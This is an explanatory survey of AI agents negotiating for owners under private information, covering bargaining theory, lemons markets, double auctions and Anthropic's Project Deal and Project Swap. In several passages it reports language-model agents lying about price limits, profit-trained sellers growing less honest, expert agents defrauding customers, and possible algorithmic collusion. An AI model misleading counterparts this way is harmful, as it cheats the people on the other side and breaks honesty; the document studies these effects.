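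Liang and Xu recommend that, before a contract becomes final, an ordinary program outside the model calculate each side's profit and block the deal if either figure is negative. They consider this check essential for baseline models but think lighter monitoring is enough for stronger ones. Firms don't have to share secrets, since each can run its half of the check with its own costs or demand forecast. The check would also catch losses caused by persuasion or disobedience, because it evaluates only the contract.

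Even strong models may need a profit check when they negotiate with unfamiliar partners. In 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different providers, three contracts lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A profit check makes each agent individually rational, meaning that it won't accept a contract that loses money, but it doesn't prevent delay or a poor share of the gains. A contract that left an owner $1 of a $961 surplus would still pass.

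### Who gets the surplus

The discount factors in the prompts had a large effect on how the agents divided the surplus:

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share, models | Buyer's share, equilibrium | Rounds, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 71% | 91% | 2.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% | 51% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51% | 25% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 13% | 2.63 |

More patient agents got a larger share, as in Rubinstein's model, but the splits were much closer to even than in equilibrium. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 barely changed the buyer's share, although the equilibrium share falls by about half.

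Liang and Xu compared the effects of patience, model tier, the buyer's demand and which side opened the negotiation. Together, these four factors explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. The comparison leaves out the model's developer, which had a large effect. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

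The discount factor differs from the other influences because an owner can change it by editing one number. When people bargain for themselves, their patience depends on what waiting really costs them. An AI agent acts on the patience set in its prompt, so an owner can make the agent more patient than the owner's real cost of delay would justify.

Liang and Xu tested this by varying one agent's factor while keeping the other's at 0.9, then valuing the results at the owner's true cost of delay. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most as sellers if their prompt gave an exaggerated factor of 0.9. As buyers, three did best with an exaggerated factor, four with the true one and two with a lower one. Exaggeration helps most sellers, but many buyers gain more from a quicker deal or a better chance of agreement.

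The prompts presented each factor to both agents as fact, so the other side always believed the exaggeration. A real counterpart would see only the agent's behaviour and could doubt any claim about its patience.

### If both owners exaggerate

Suppose each owner's true discount factor is 0.7 and each can write either 0.7 or 0.9 into its agent's prompt. If both agents know the two prompted factors and take turns as in Rubinstein's model, the seller gets the following shares, averaged over who opens:

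| | Buyer's prompt: 0.7 | Buyer's prompt: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's prompt: 0.7 | 50% | 23% |
| Seller's prompt: 0.9 | 77% | 50% |

The buyer's owner and the seller's owner each do better by writing 0.9, whatever the other does. If both do so, they are back at an even split, and each then has a reason to write 0.95, then 0.99, and so on. In this model the escalation wastes nothing, because the agents know everything relevant and agree in the first round.

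When information is private, the race can cost the owners money. Suppose the seller faces a buyer with a value of $80 or $100, and each owner's true factor is 0.5. If both owners put their true factor in the prompt, the seller asks $90, which every $100 buyer accepts, and then $80. The two sides together keep an average of $34 out of a possible $36. If both owners write 0.9 instead, the agents bargain for up to three rounds, as in the earlier example, and the owners keep only $29. The seller's owner is hurt most, earning $17.48 instead of $26, because a buyer that seems willing to wait forces the seller to start at a much lower price.

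Liang and Xu leave the case where both owners choose the factors strategically to future work. However, one of their variations comes close to what would happen if both owners kept raising their factors. They removed discounting from both prompts, so the agents bargained as if delay cost nothing. Compared with negotiations where both factors were 0.9, the buyer's share barely changed, but the average length rose from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. For owners with a true factor of 0.7, a deal keeps about 43% of its value after 3.39 rounds and about 34% after 4.02. The experiment included no negotiations with 0.7 in both prompts, so the full cost of misstating the factor is unknown.

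Agents can avoid waste when only their patience is hidden, which is not always true when their values are hidden. If they know that the buyer values an item at $80 and the seller at $60, they can trade at $70 immediately, however patient each claims to be. Exaggerating its patience helps an agent only while the price is still negotiable. Liang and Xu suggest limiting the number of rounds and using final-offer procedures for urgent contracts. A limit favors whichever agent makes the last offer, and it works only if it is binding.

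## Goods whose quality only the seller knows

In the negotiations discussed so far, one side's secret mattered to the other only through the terms of the deal. A seller that learns a buyer would pay $80 can ask for more, but the item is still worth $60 to the seller. Other secrets affect what the item is worth to both sides. A seller's agent may know that a used server has failing disks or that a dataset is full of duplicates, and the buyer's agent would pay less if it knew too. Economists call these *interdependent values*. Trade can then collapse completely, even when both sides know that every sale would benefit them both.

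### A market without a price

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its example, because their owners know better than buyers which ones are "lemons", or bad cars. In a version of the example scaled to dollars, the seller's value for an item is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the buyer values the same item at 1.5 times as much. Every sale would create a gain, $25 on average, but only the seller knows the item's quality.

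If the buyer offers $60, sellers who value their items above $60 refuse. The remaining items are worth $30 to their sellers on average and therefore $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 per purchase. If the buyer offers $20, it gets items worth $15 to it on average and loses $5. At any price, the buyer gets items worth three quarters of what it pays, so it does best to offer nothing, and the two sides forgo the whole $25. The cause is *adverse selection*, in which a lower price drives away the best items first.

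People find this hard to see. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman gave experimental subjects a puzzle with the same numbers, about taking over a company. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that over 90% made an offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. They reasoned that the average company is worth $50 to its owners and $75 to the bidder, and ignored what acceptance would reveal. Practice hardly helped in a later experiment, where only five of 69 business students learned to bid $1 or less while playing 20 times with feedback.

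The same mistake can also make buyers bid too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits an experiment in which the company's value to the seller ran from 0.5 to 1. A buyer does best by bidding 1, which every seller accepts. A buyer who forgets that a higher bid attracts better companies would bid 0.81, and the participants bid even less.

Language models made the first kind of error in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025). The models bid on an item that was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only an estimate of its value. The bidder who overestimates the value most tends to win. In auctions where the winner paid its own bid, winning models lost money on average, and their losses more than doubled as the number of bidders rose from four to seven. Current models may do better, and they probably know the takeover puzzle from textbooks,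 but that doesn't guarantee they will avoid the error in an unfamiliar negotiation. In an auction experiment that Thaler describes, construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students, apparently because their rules of thumb worked only in their own trade.

### What the best rules can achieve

Akerlof considered only a single price for all sellers. Samuelson in 1984 and Myerson in 1985 extended the analysis to every possible mechanism, and Ausubel and colleagues state their result. A seller with value v again needs an information rent so that it does not pose as one with a better item, at a cost of F(v)/f(v) per sale. The buyer has no secret and needs no rent. If g(v) is what the item is worth to the buyer and p(v) is the chance of a sale, a trading plan is feasible only if p(v) never rises with v and

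the average over all sellers of p(v) × [g(v) − v − F(v)/f(v)] is at least zero.

In Akerlof's example, a sale creates a gain of v/2 and a rent of v, so the bracket is −v/2. Selling an item worth $60 to its seller creates a gain of $30 but costs $60 in rent. Sales with large gains could finance some of the others when the buyer's and seller's values were independent, but here every sale runs a deficit, so no mechanism produces any trade.

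If the buyer values the item at β times the seller's value, the bracket becomes (β − 2)v. At β = 2, a price of $100 works for everyone, because the average item is worth $100 to the buyer. At β = 1.99, nothing sells. Trade stops this abruptly because the worst items are worthless. If sellers' values run from $20 to $100 and the factor is 1.5, the best rules amount to a fixed price of $60. Half the sellers then sell, but the two sides keep only a third of the first-best gains, because the better items stay with their owners. With private values spread evenly over the same range, the best rules instead excluded the least valuable deals and preserved 84% of the gains.

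For some prior beliefs about quality, the best rules also require the buyer to complete purchases it would rather refuse. An offer reveals something about quality, so the buyer may want to withdraw once it sees the terms. Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri (2014), in *The Role of Commitment in Bilateral Trade*, compared rules that let the buyer withdraw with bargaining in which the seller makes all the offers. If both sides are patient enough, bargaining can produce total gains as large as those under any rules that let the buyer withdraw. An intermediary can then improve on the best bargaining outcome only if it can bind the buyer before the buyer sees the terms.

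Even a little private information can eliminate nearly all the gains from trade. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) gives an example in which the seller learns only whether an item is of very low quality. Buyers may believe that anyone willing to sell has such an item, and sellers of better items then cannot get an acceptable price. If the very low-quality items are the worst tenth, this equilibrium achieves less than 1% of first-best gains. If the seller knew nothing about quality, the same game would achieve 75%. The example also has much better equilibria, but the rules do not ensure that the agents reach one.

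### When words carry information

The seller of a good item wants to tell buyers that it is good. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it is free to make, nobody can check it and it binds no one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides' interests partly agree.

Suppose a supplier's agent knows how many units a shop will need, which is equally likely to be any number up to 100. The shop wants to order exactly that many, but the supplier wants it to order 10 more. If the shop believed the exact figures the agent reported, the agent would add 10 to each. If the shop then subtracted 10, the agent would add 20, and so on, so the shop can't trust exact figures.

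The supplier can credibly make a vague statement, such as whether the need is under or over 30. The shop would then order 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the need is exactly 30, the supplier's ideal order is 40, which is 25 away from both. If the need is lower, it prefers an order of 15, and if it is higher, it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the supplier wanted only 5 extra units, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, it could not credibly tell the shop anything about the need.

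Talk conveys information here because a supplier that sees low demand wants a smaller order than one that sees high demand. In Akerlof's market, however, every seller wants the highest possible price, whatever the quality. If calling a good "excellent" raised its price, every seller would do it, and buyers would ignore the word.

When traders' price limits are secret, talk can help if it affects whether they go on negotiating. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied traders who could say whether they were keen before submitting sealed prices. A buyer who sounds keen can expect a worse price, but the seller is more likely to continue negotiating. Buyers with a lot to gain accept that trade-off and those with little to gain don't, so the seller learns something from what they say. Talk changes which deals happen, but it cannot raise the total gains above the second best.

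A price can be more credible than words, because a high price risks losing the sale. In another of Durvasula and Roughgarden's examples, scaled to dollars, an item is either standard or superior, and a superior one is worth twice as much to the same trader. If the buyer could see that an item was superior, a seller who valued it at just over $100 would ask about $150 and sell a quarter of the time. When the buyer can't see quality, owners of standard items would copy that price. To deter them, the seller has to ask about $196, which only 2% of buyers accept. This equilibrium achieves two thirds of the first-best gains from trade, and the worst equilibrium achieves an eighth.

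### When sellers can prove their claims

Sellers can sometimes show quality directly, for example by letting the buyer's agent run tests on a random sample of a dataset. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if proof is free, even sellers of low-quality goods end up revealing their quality.

In Akerlof's example, suppose that at first no seller proves quality. Buyers then value an unproved item at $75 on average. Sellers with better-than-average items prove their quality to get a higher price. The remaining items are worth at most $50 to their sellers and $37.50 on average to buyers, so the better half of these sellers now gain by proving quality too. The next average is $18.75, and the process continues until only the worst item remains unproved. Economists call this *unraveling*. Buyers take a lack of proof as a sign of low quality, every quality becomes known, and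 all the deals can go ahead.

Unraveling can fail for several reasons:

- **Proof costs money.** Suppose an inspection costs $10 and the seller gets the whole gain from a sale. Inspection then isn't worthwhile for items worth less than $20 to their sellers. These items form a small version of Akerlof's market and don't sell. After the cost of inspections, the traders keep $16 of the possible $25.
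- **Some honest sellers have no proof.** Silence is then ambiguous. If sellers have to sell at whatever price they can get, half of them cannot prove anything and buyers compete, an unproved item fetches about $62. Sellers who could prove that their items are worth less than about $41 to them do better by staying silent.
- **The buyer sets the price.** Proof that an item is worth $60 to the seller also reveals the seller's reservation price. A buyer that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer will then offer barely more than $60, so the seller gains almost nothing from the proof and won't pay for it.
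- **Buyers aren't suspicious enough.** If they value unproved items as if they were average, sellers of poor items can keep quiet and profit.

Language models may well have this last weakness, since the winning bidders in the auctions did not allow enough for what winning implied.

### How often language models mislead each other

*Used Car Salesbots?* tests secret price limits, not hidden quality, despite its title. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had copies of the same model bargain with each other over ten kinds of groceries for up to six rounds. They ran 320 negotiations each with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's. Depending on the negotiation, both agents, only one or neither knew the other's limit.

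Some statements were plainly false. An Opus 4.7 seller that could have taken $1.32 for a loaf of bread said, "I can't go below $2.30". But a GPT-5.2 seller disclosed its true minimum of $1.20 for bananas and still sold them for $1.55.

Three models graded the same sample of 640 negotiations and disagreed about how often sellers lied. Outright lies made up 3% of GPT-5.2's ratings of sellers, 13% of GLM 5.2's and 25% of Claude Fable 5's. One of the researchers graded 20 negotiations and was stricter than all three models, agreeing most often with Fable 5. The true rate may therefore be nearer the top of the range, though 20 negotiations graded by one person are limited evidence.

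The judges also rated credulity, from 0 for an agent that distrusts everything to 4 for one that trusts even against its own interest. GLM 5.2's average ratings for agents facing a better-informed partner were between 1.9 and 2.6, near the middle of the scale. Surprisingly, the less-informed agents got the better deals. When only the seller knew both limits, prices were below an even split by 8% to 21% of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew both, prices were above it by 13% to 18%. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's limit about two thirds of the time, because they didn't know where it was. Informed agents knew that a deal was possible and tended to settle for one.

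Misleading claims therefore did little harm between untrained models, but this is only weak evidence that they would do little harm when quality is hidden. A buyer that knows what bread is worth to it can lose part of the gain by believing a false claim about costs, but it can still avoid overpaying. If it believes a false claim about quality, it may pay more than the item is worth. Training a seller for profit also removed much of the buyers' protection. Untrained buyers kept 63% of the surplus against the untrained seller, but against one trained Qwen3-8B seller they paid on average slightly more than their own limits. The seller's honesty grade fell by 0.72 points after training, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points.

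*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closer to Akerlof's problem. It simulates markets for services such as repairs, where the expert knows what the customer needs and the customer may never find out. Experts with default or selfish instructions aimed to defraud customers when they could. In single encounters without liability rules, only an expert instructed to care about total gains consistently attracted customers. Over 16 rounds, most customers entered the market, but they looked for low prices and ignored the markups that gave experts a reason to cheat. Compared with people in an earlier experiment, the models took part more often and paid lower prices, and fraud was more polarised.

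### Whether trained honesty could replace incentives

If a developer could train its models never to pose as another type, the agents would need no information rent. A developer can give every copy of a model the same dispositions, whereas people differ in honesty and can hide how honest they are. In the repair markets, telling experts to care about fairness or total gains was enough to nearly eliminate dishonesty.

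How much honesty this requires depends on what information is private. For hidden quality, it may be enough that the agent never lies. The buyer can ask whether the item is worth at least $50 to its seller. An honest agent with such an item will say yes, so if the agent declines to answer, the buyer can infer that the item is probably worth less. Honest answers then serve as proof at no cost, and unraveling follows, subject to the same exceptions.

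Price limits require more, since an agent that never lies can still inflate its offers. It would have to be candid and name its true value. Suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the agents trade at the midpoint of the prices they name. An agent that exaggerates follows the equilibrium plan for this game, or names its true value where the plan would have it give ground. The average profit for its owner is then:

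| | Other agent is candid | Other agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is candid | $8.33 | $5.21 |
| Own agent exaggerates | $10.68 | $7.03 |

Both owners earn more when both agents are candid than when both exaggerate, but each owner earns more with an agent that exaggerates, whatever the other chooses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes precise the objection that an honest agent loses to a dishonest one. Training agents to be candid helps their owners only if the other side's agents have had the same training, or if nobody can choose a different model.

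Lies about quality also hurt honest sellers. Suppose half of all items are good, worth $80 to the seller and $120 to the buyer, and half are bad, worth $20 and $30. If every agent is honest, all of them can sell. If a fifth of the agents with bad items call them good, an item described as good is worth only $105 to the buyer on average. A liar can then sell for up to $105 instead of at most $30, while an honest seller of a good item can get at most $105 instead of $120. Once more than four fifths of the agents with bad items lie, an item described as good is worth less than $80 to the buyer, and sellers of good items leave the market. Akerlof counted this lost legitimate business, along with the money taken from cheated buyers, as a cost of dishonesty.

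The example also shows that a market can still work when some sellers lie. But the buyer has to know roughly how common lying is, and the selling agent's owner knows more about the agent's honesty than the buyer does. Owners can switch to another model, change the instructions or retrain an open model. Training agents to be honest is therefore most useful where the other side can verify which agent it is dealing with, and that verification is a separate problem.

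An owner can also lie to its own agent. In *Talking terms*, a study in the journal *Decision Sciences*, language models bargained as suppliers and retailers when the supplier's cost was public, private, ambiguous or deceptive. They negotiated order quantities and wholesale prices under uncertain demand. Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* traces this design to Davis and Hyndman's experiment with people. The models agreed more readily than people, which made the supply chain more efficient but could divide the gains less equally. When the researchers misled agents into overestimating their own costs, the supplier could gain more, while the retailer gained less and total gains fell.

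An agent trained to be honest can still make false claims about quality, because it sincerely repeats what its owner has told it. A money-back guarantee can help if the buyer can observe the quality after the sale and someone can enforce the refund. The owner then has to refund the buyer for a false claim, whether or not the agent believed it.

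## Markets in which agents trade for people

A seller's agent that faces a single buyer can raise the price by pretending to be reluctant. If other sellers offer the same item, pretending gains the agent little because the buyer can go to one of them instead. Economists therefore expect private information to do less harm in large markets. A marketplace with many AI agents might waste less than the same agents bargaining in pairs.

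### What a lie gains in a larger market

Suppose four agents each have one copy of the same item to sell, and four others each want to buy one. Their private values are:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $15 | $40 | $60 | $85 |
| Buyers | $95 | $80 | $64 | $30 |

In the first best, the first three sellers sell to the first three buyers, for a total gain of $124. At any price between $60 and $64, exactly three agents want to sell and three want to buy. Suppose a platform runs a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, and sets the price at $62, the middle of this range.

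If the $15 seller claims that its value is $50, the price does not change, because it still depends on the $60 seller and the $64 buyer. The $15 seller can get at most $64, by claiming exactly that value, and it loses the sale if it claims more. Lying can therefore gain it at most $2. If it had faced the $64 buyer alone and they had split the difference, it would have received $39.50 by being honest and up to $24.50 more by lying.

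Some lies still cause losses. If the $60 seller asks $63 and the $64 buyer bids $61, their sale fails. But that sale was worth only $4, and the more valuable sales go ahead. As more traders join, the values on either side of the market price move closer together, so each agent has less influence on the price and the sales at risk are worth less.

### How fast the loss shrinks

Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, worked out how quickly this happens. They extended Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis to many buyers and sellers who each trade one unit, and kept the other assumptions, including independent values and no outside money. With n buyers and n sellers, the best possible rules lose at most a constant times (ln n)/n² of first-best gains. The results for values spread evenly from $0 to $100 are:

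| Traders on each side | Smallest difference at which the last pair trades | Gains lost, best rules | Gains lost, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | $18.41 | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | $10.91 | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | $7.64 | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | $3.99 | 0.2% | 12.6% |

Going from six traders on each side to twelve roughly halves the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost that the last pair needs to trade. The share of beneficial sales that fail then falls by about half, and each failed sale is worth about half as much, so the share of possible gains that is lost falls to about a quarter of what it was.

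Pooling traders also increases the possible gains, because each item can go to a buyer who values it highly. Four separate pairs would gain an average of $14.06 each under the best rules. In a single market, the same eight agents would gain $21.88 per pair.

A fixed price improves much more slowly than a double auction as the market grows. If the price is $50, the number of willing sellers rarely equals the number of willing buyers, so a lottery has to decide who misses out. When there are too many sellers, one who values the item at $0 is as likely to miss out as one who values it at $49. A double auction would drop the $49 seller first, because it uses the prices traders report.

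The best rules depend on the prior, and Gresik and Satterthwaite found it hard to imagine a real institution that changes its rules whenever the prior changes. They conjectured that an ordinary sealed-bid double auction with fixed rules would improve at the same rate, and they report that Satterthwaite and Steven Williams soon proved this for one version of the auction.

### A double auction with honest reports

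In an ordinary double auction, agents can gain by slightly misstating their values, but they need some idea of the other traders' values to know how much to misstate. In 1992, Preston McAfee designed a double auction in which each agent does best by reporting its value honestly, whatever the others do. According to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, the auction may discard the least valuable beneficial sale to keep its budget balanced.

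In the example with four buyers and four sellers, making all three beneficial sales would require a subsidy. To make honest reporting best for each buyer whatever the others report, the platform must charge the buyer the lowest amount it could have reported and still bought the item, which is $60 for each of the three buyers. For the same reason, the platform must pay each seller the highest amount the seller could have reported and still sold, which is $64. The platform would lose $4 on each sale, or $12 in total.

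McAfee's auction avoids this deficit as follows:

1. It ranks the sellers from the lowest value up and the buyers from the highest value down, and finds the last pair that could gain from trading. This is the third pair, with values of $60 and $64.
2. It takes the midpoint of the next pair's values. For the $85 seller and the $30 buyer, this is $57.50. If both members of the third pair would accept that price, all three pairs trade at it.
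3. The $60 seller would refuse $57.50, so the auction cancels the third sale. The two remaining buyers pay $64 each, and the two remaining sellers receive $60 each.

The agents lose the sale worth $4 and make the other two, worth $120 together. The platform keeps $8. If the fourth seller had valued the item at $94 instead of $85, the midpoint would have been $62, and all three sales would have gone ahead at that price.

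No agent can gain by lying, because agents that do not trade always set the price it faces. The $80 buyer pays $64 whether it reports $80 or $70, and if it reports less than $64, it loses the item and the $16 gain. The $64 buyer could get an item by claiming a value above $80, but it would have to pay $80.

The cancelled sale is always the least valuable one, so if ten sales would benefit both sides, the auction loses at most a tenth of the gains. With only one buyer and one seller, nobody outside the trade can submit a report that could set the price. This is why, as Hagerty and Rogerson found, requiring such strict honesty leaves a single pair with little besides fixed prices.

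The auction needs no outside money, but it isn't strictly budget balanced, since buyers can pay more than sellers receive. The platform can keep the difference as a fee. In return, the agents don't need to share a prior or guess one another's values, which makes the auction attractive for software agents whose beliefs nobody can verify.

### Many traders without competition

A large number of traders helps only if they compete. In a matching market, each buyer can trade only with certain sellers, perhaps because only some parts fit its machine. If a hundred buyers each depend on a different sole supplier, the market is in effect a hundred separate negotiations. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* proves that the best rules still keep at least half of first-best gains in matching markets, as they do for a single pair, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

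If an outsider adds a subsidy worth 1% of first-best gains, the guaranteed share rises from 50% to at least 56.6%. A 10% subsidy raises it to about 73.5%.

Competition also disappears if agents on the same side act together. Suppose one firm controls the $15, $40 and $60 sellers in the earlier example. With all three items on offer, the price is $62 and the firm makes $71. If it holds back the $60 item, only two items can sell, and the price in the middle of the new range is $72. The firm then makes $89, although the market as a whole loses a sale worth $4. Separate firms' agents might learn to do the same without an explicit agreement. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed with technology, covers algorithmic collusion and concludes about the impossibility results that "only their cost moves".

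Software agents could make markets more competitive, because they can contact every seller of a common item in seconds. More competition would probably reduce losses from private information more than better bargaining would. But somebody has to collect the offers and decide who trades with whom. According to Aldridge, the technical standards for commerce between agents still lack a layer for this step, called allocation.

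### Three players and a table of chips

Without a platform that sets a price, traders in even a small market can miss much of the possible gain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, equally likely to be anywhere from 10 cents to $1. For example, a player who valued blue chips at 20 cents might give ten of them to a player who valued them at 90 cents, in return for ten green ones. The first player would gain $3 and the second $4.

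The three players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each made three proposals. The other two simultaneously decided whether to accept, and if both did, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. The researchers calculated the largest total gain that any redistribution of the chips could have produced without making any player worse off. Each group contained only people, only language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) or only statistical agents.

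The statistical agents achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. In the game with three colours, language models reached 62% and people 59%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. People made proposals that looked fair but often failed, while the language models made cautious, generous ones that other language models usually accepted. This generosity would probably earn less against a partner who didn't return it.

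The way the statistical agents handled refusals helps explain why their selfish proposals succeeded. Each agent listed the values the other players might have and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. After every answer, it crossed off the values that the answer ruled out. It could trust the answers because all these agents accepted any trade that gained them something. A fully strategic agent might refuse a profitable offer in the hope of a better one, but these agents never did, so their 80% doesn't show what fully strategic agents would achieve.

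Private information also doesn't account for the whole shortfall. The benchmark assumes that someone knows every value and can move all the chips at once, while the players had only nine proposals and could swap only two colours at a time.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal, which ran in December 2025, was a market in which, as in many real markets, most items were one of a kind and nobody set a common price. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees again. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

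Four markets ran in parallel with the same people and items, and this was the only one whose deals the owners carried out. In two of them, including this one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it received $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

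A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing their combined gain. Opus users also made about two more deals each than Haiku users, which could mean that the weaker model missed worthwhile trades. But the agents competed for the same items, so an Opus user's extra deal may have replaced one that a Haiku user would have made. The real market had 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, so there is no clear sign that Haiku agents reduced the total. The experiment cannot show how close any of the markets came to the first best, because the researchers did not know what every item was worth to every participant.

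Competition among buyers did raise some prices. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. In another run, Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. Most of the $30 difference came from Opus's higher asking price, but the rival bidders raised the price further without the seller having to persuade anyone.

The owners did not notice the difference in quality, so those with weaker agents would have had no reason to replace them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, owners rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them in each, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

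Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once it allowed for sellers' asking prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In Vaccaro and colleagues' contest, however, dominant agents earned more in simple sales. The two results are compatible because the contest was large enough to detect effects that would not show up in 69 people's trades. Its entrants also wrote their prompts to win, while the employees mostly gave brief instructions to agents that would deal with their colleagues.

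### When the agent does not know what its owner wants

The bargaining theorems assume that each agent knows its own private value, but an agent that trades for a person often has only an estimate of that value. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste well but had not learned from a short interview what he already owned.

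Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents estimate people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, for comparison with their agents' rankings.

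The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent typically ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But in the other 39% of pairs, the agent would have chosen the book its owner liked less. These mistakes matter less if the owner liked both books about equally.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. The researchers also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents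 knowingly accepted books they ranked lower so that every agent could get one.

A larger market doesn't reduce this kind of loss. Suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and there are so many traders that the price stays at $50 whatever any one agent does. Each agent's estimate of its owner's value is either $20 too high or $20 too low, with equal odds. A buyer's agent then makes a mistake in two situations:

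- The owner's value is between $30 and $50, and the estimate is too high. The agent buys at a loss.
- The owner's value is between $50 and $70, and the estimate is too low. The agent passes up a good purchase.

Each of the two mistakes happens 10% of the time and costs the owner $10 on average, so the expected loss is $2. This is 16% of the $12.50 the owner would gain on average with perfect knowledge. Sellers lose the same share. A single pair of perfectly informed agents loses about as much to private information, even under the best rules. Adding traders removes the loss from private information but not the loss from mistakes. Better estimates reduce the loss from mistakes. If the estimates were off by $10 instead of $20, it would be 4% of the gains.

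Better trading rules don't correct an agent's mistaken estimate of what a deal is worth to the person it trades for. In McAfee's double auction, an agent does best by reporting its value honestly, but that value is its own estimate. A rule that agents never accept a deal worse than no deal relies on the same estimate. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for supply contracts, but it wouldn't work for a novel, because nobody has written down what the novel is worth to the person who will read it.

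The agent could ask its owner more questions, but the owner can only tell it so much. Someone who says "I like long historical novels" implicitly ranks thousands of books in one sentence, but leaves out any preferences they didn't think to mention. Aldridge argues that successive technologies have moved the main constraint on market design from traders' rationality to speed, then to control over the order of transactions, and now to how many dimensions of their preferences participants can report.

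Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* compared the answers of agents built to imitate specific people with those people's own answers to a large social survey. Because people's preferences often change, the participants answered everything twice, two weeks apart. The agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced them two weeks later. This figure isn't comparable with the 61% from Project Swap, since it covers survey answers and uses a different scale, but it suggests that agents can model people much better than a five-minute chat allows.

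Another remedy is for the agent to check with its owner before it agrees to anything. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is considering how often agents should do this during a negotiation, and has explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. The company declined to comment. A final check would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But if the owner can still refuse, the other side can't rely on the agent's acceptance, and the owner can refuse and ask for a better price.

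## Disputes in which no deal means conflict, and what a mediator can do

When a buyer and a seller fail to agree, each keeps what it had. In a dispute, the alternative to a deal is a lawsuit, a strike or a war, in which both sides lose something. An agent may privately know how well its side would do in the conflict. If one firm's agent knows that the firm has a weak legal case, the other side would want to know too, just as a buyer would want to know about a car's hidden faults.

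### Why a deal exists and may still fail

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states ever fight. Suppose two sides dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them $20. A fight is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a deal that both prefer always exists as long as fighting costs something.

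This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they can usually divide it, if necessary with side payments or a lottery. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

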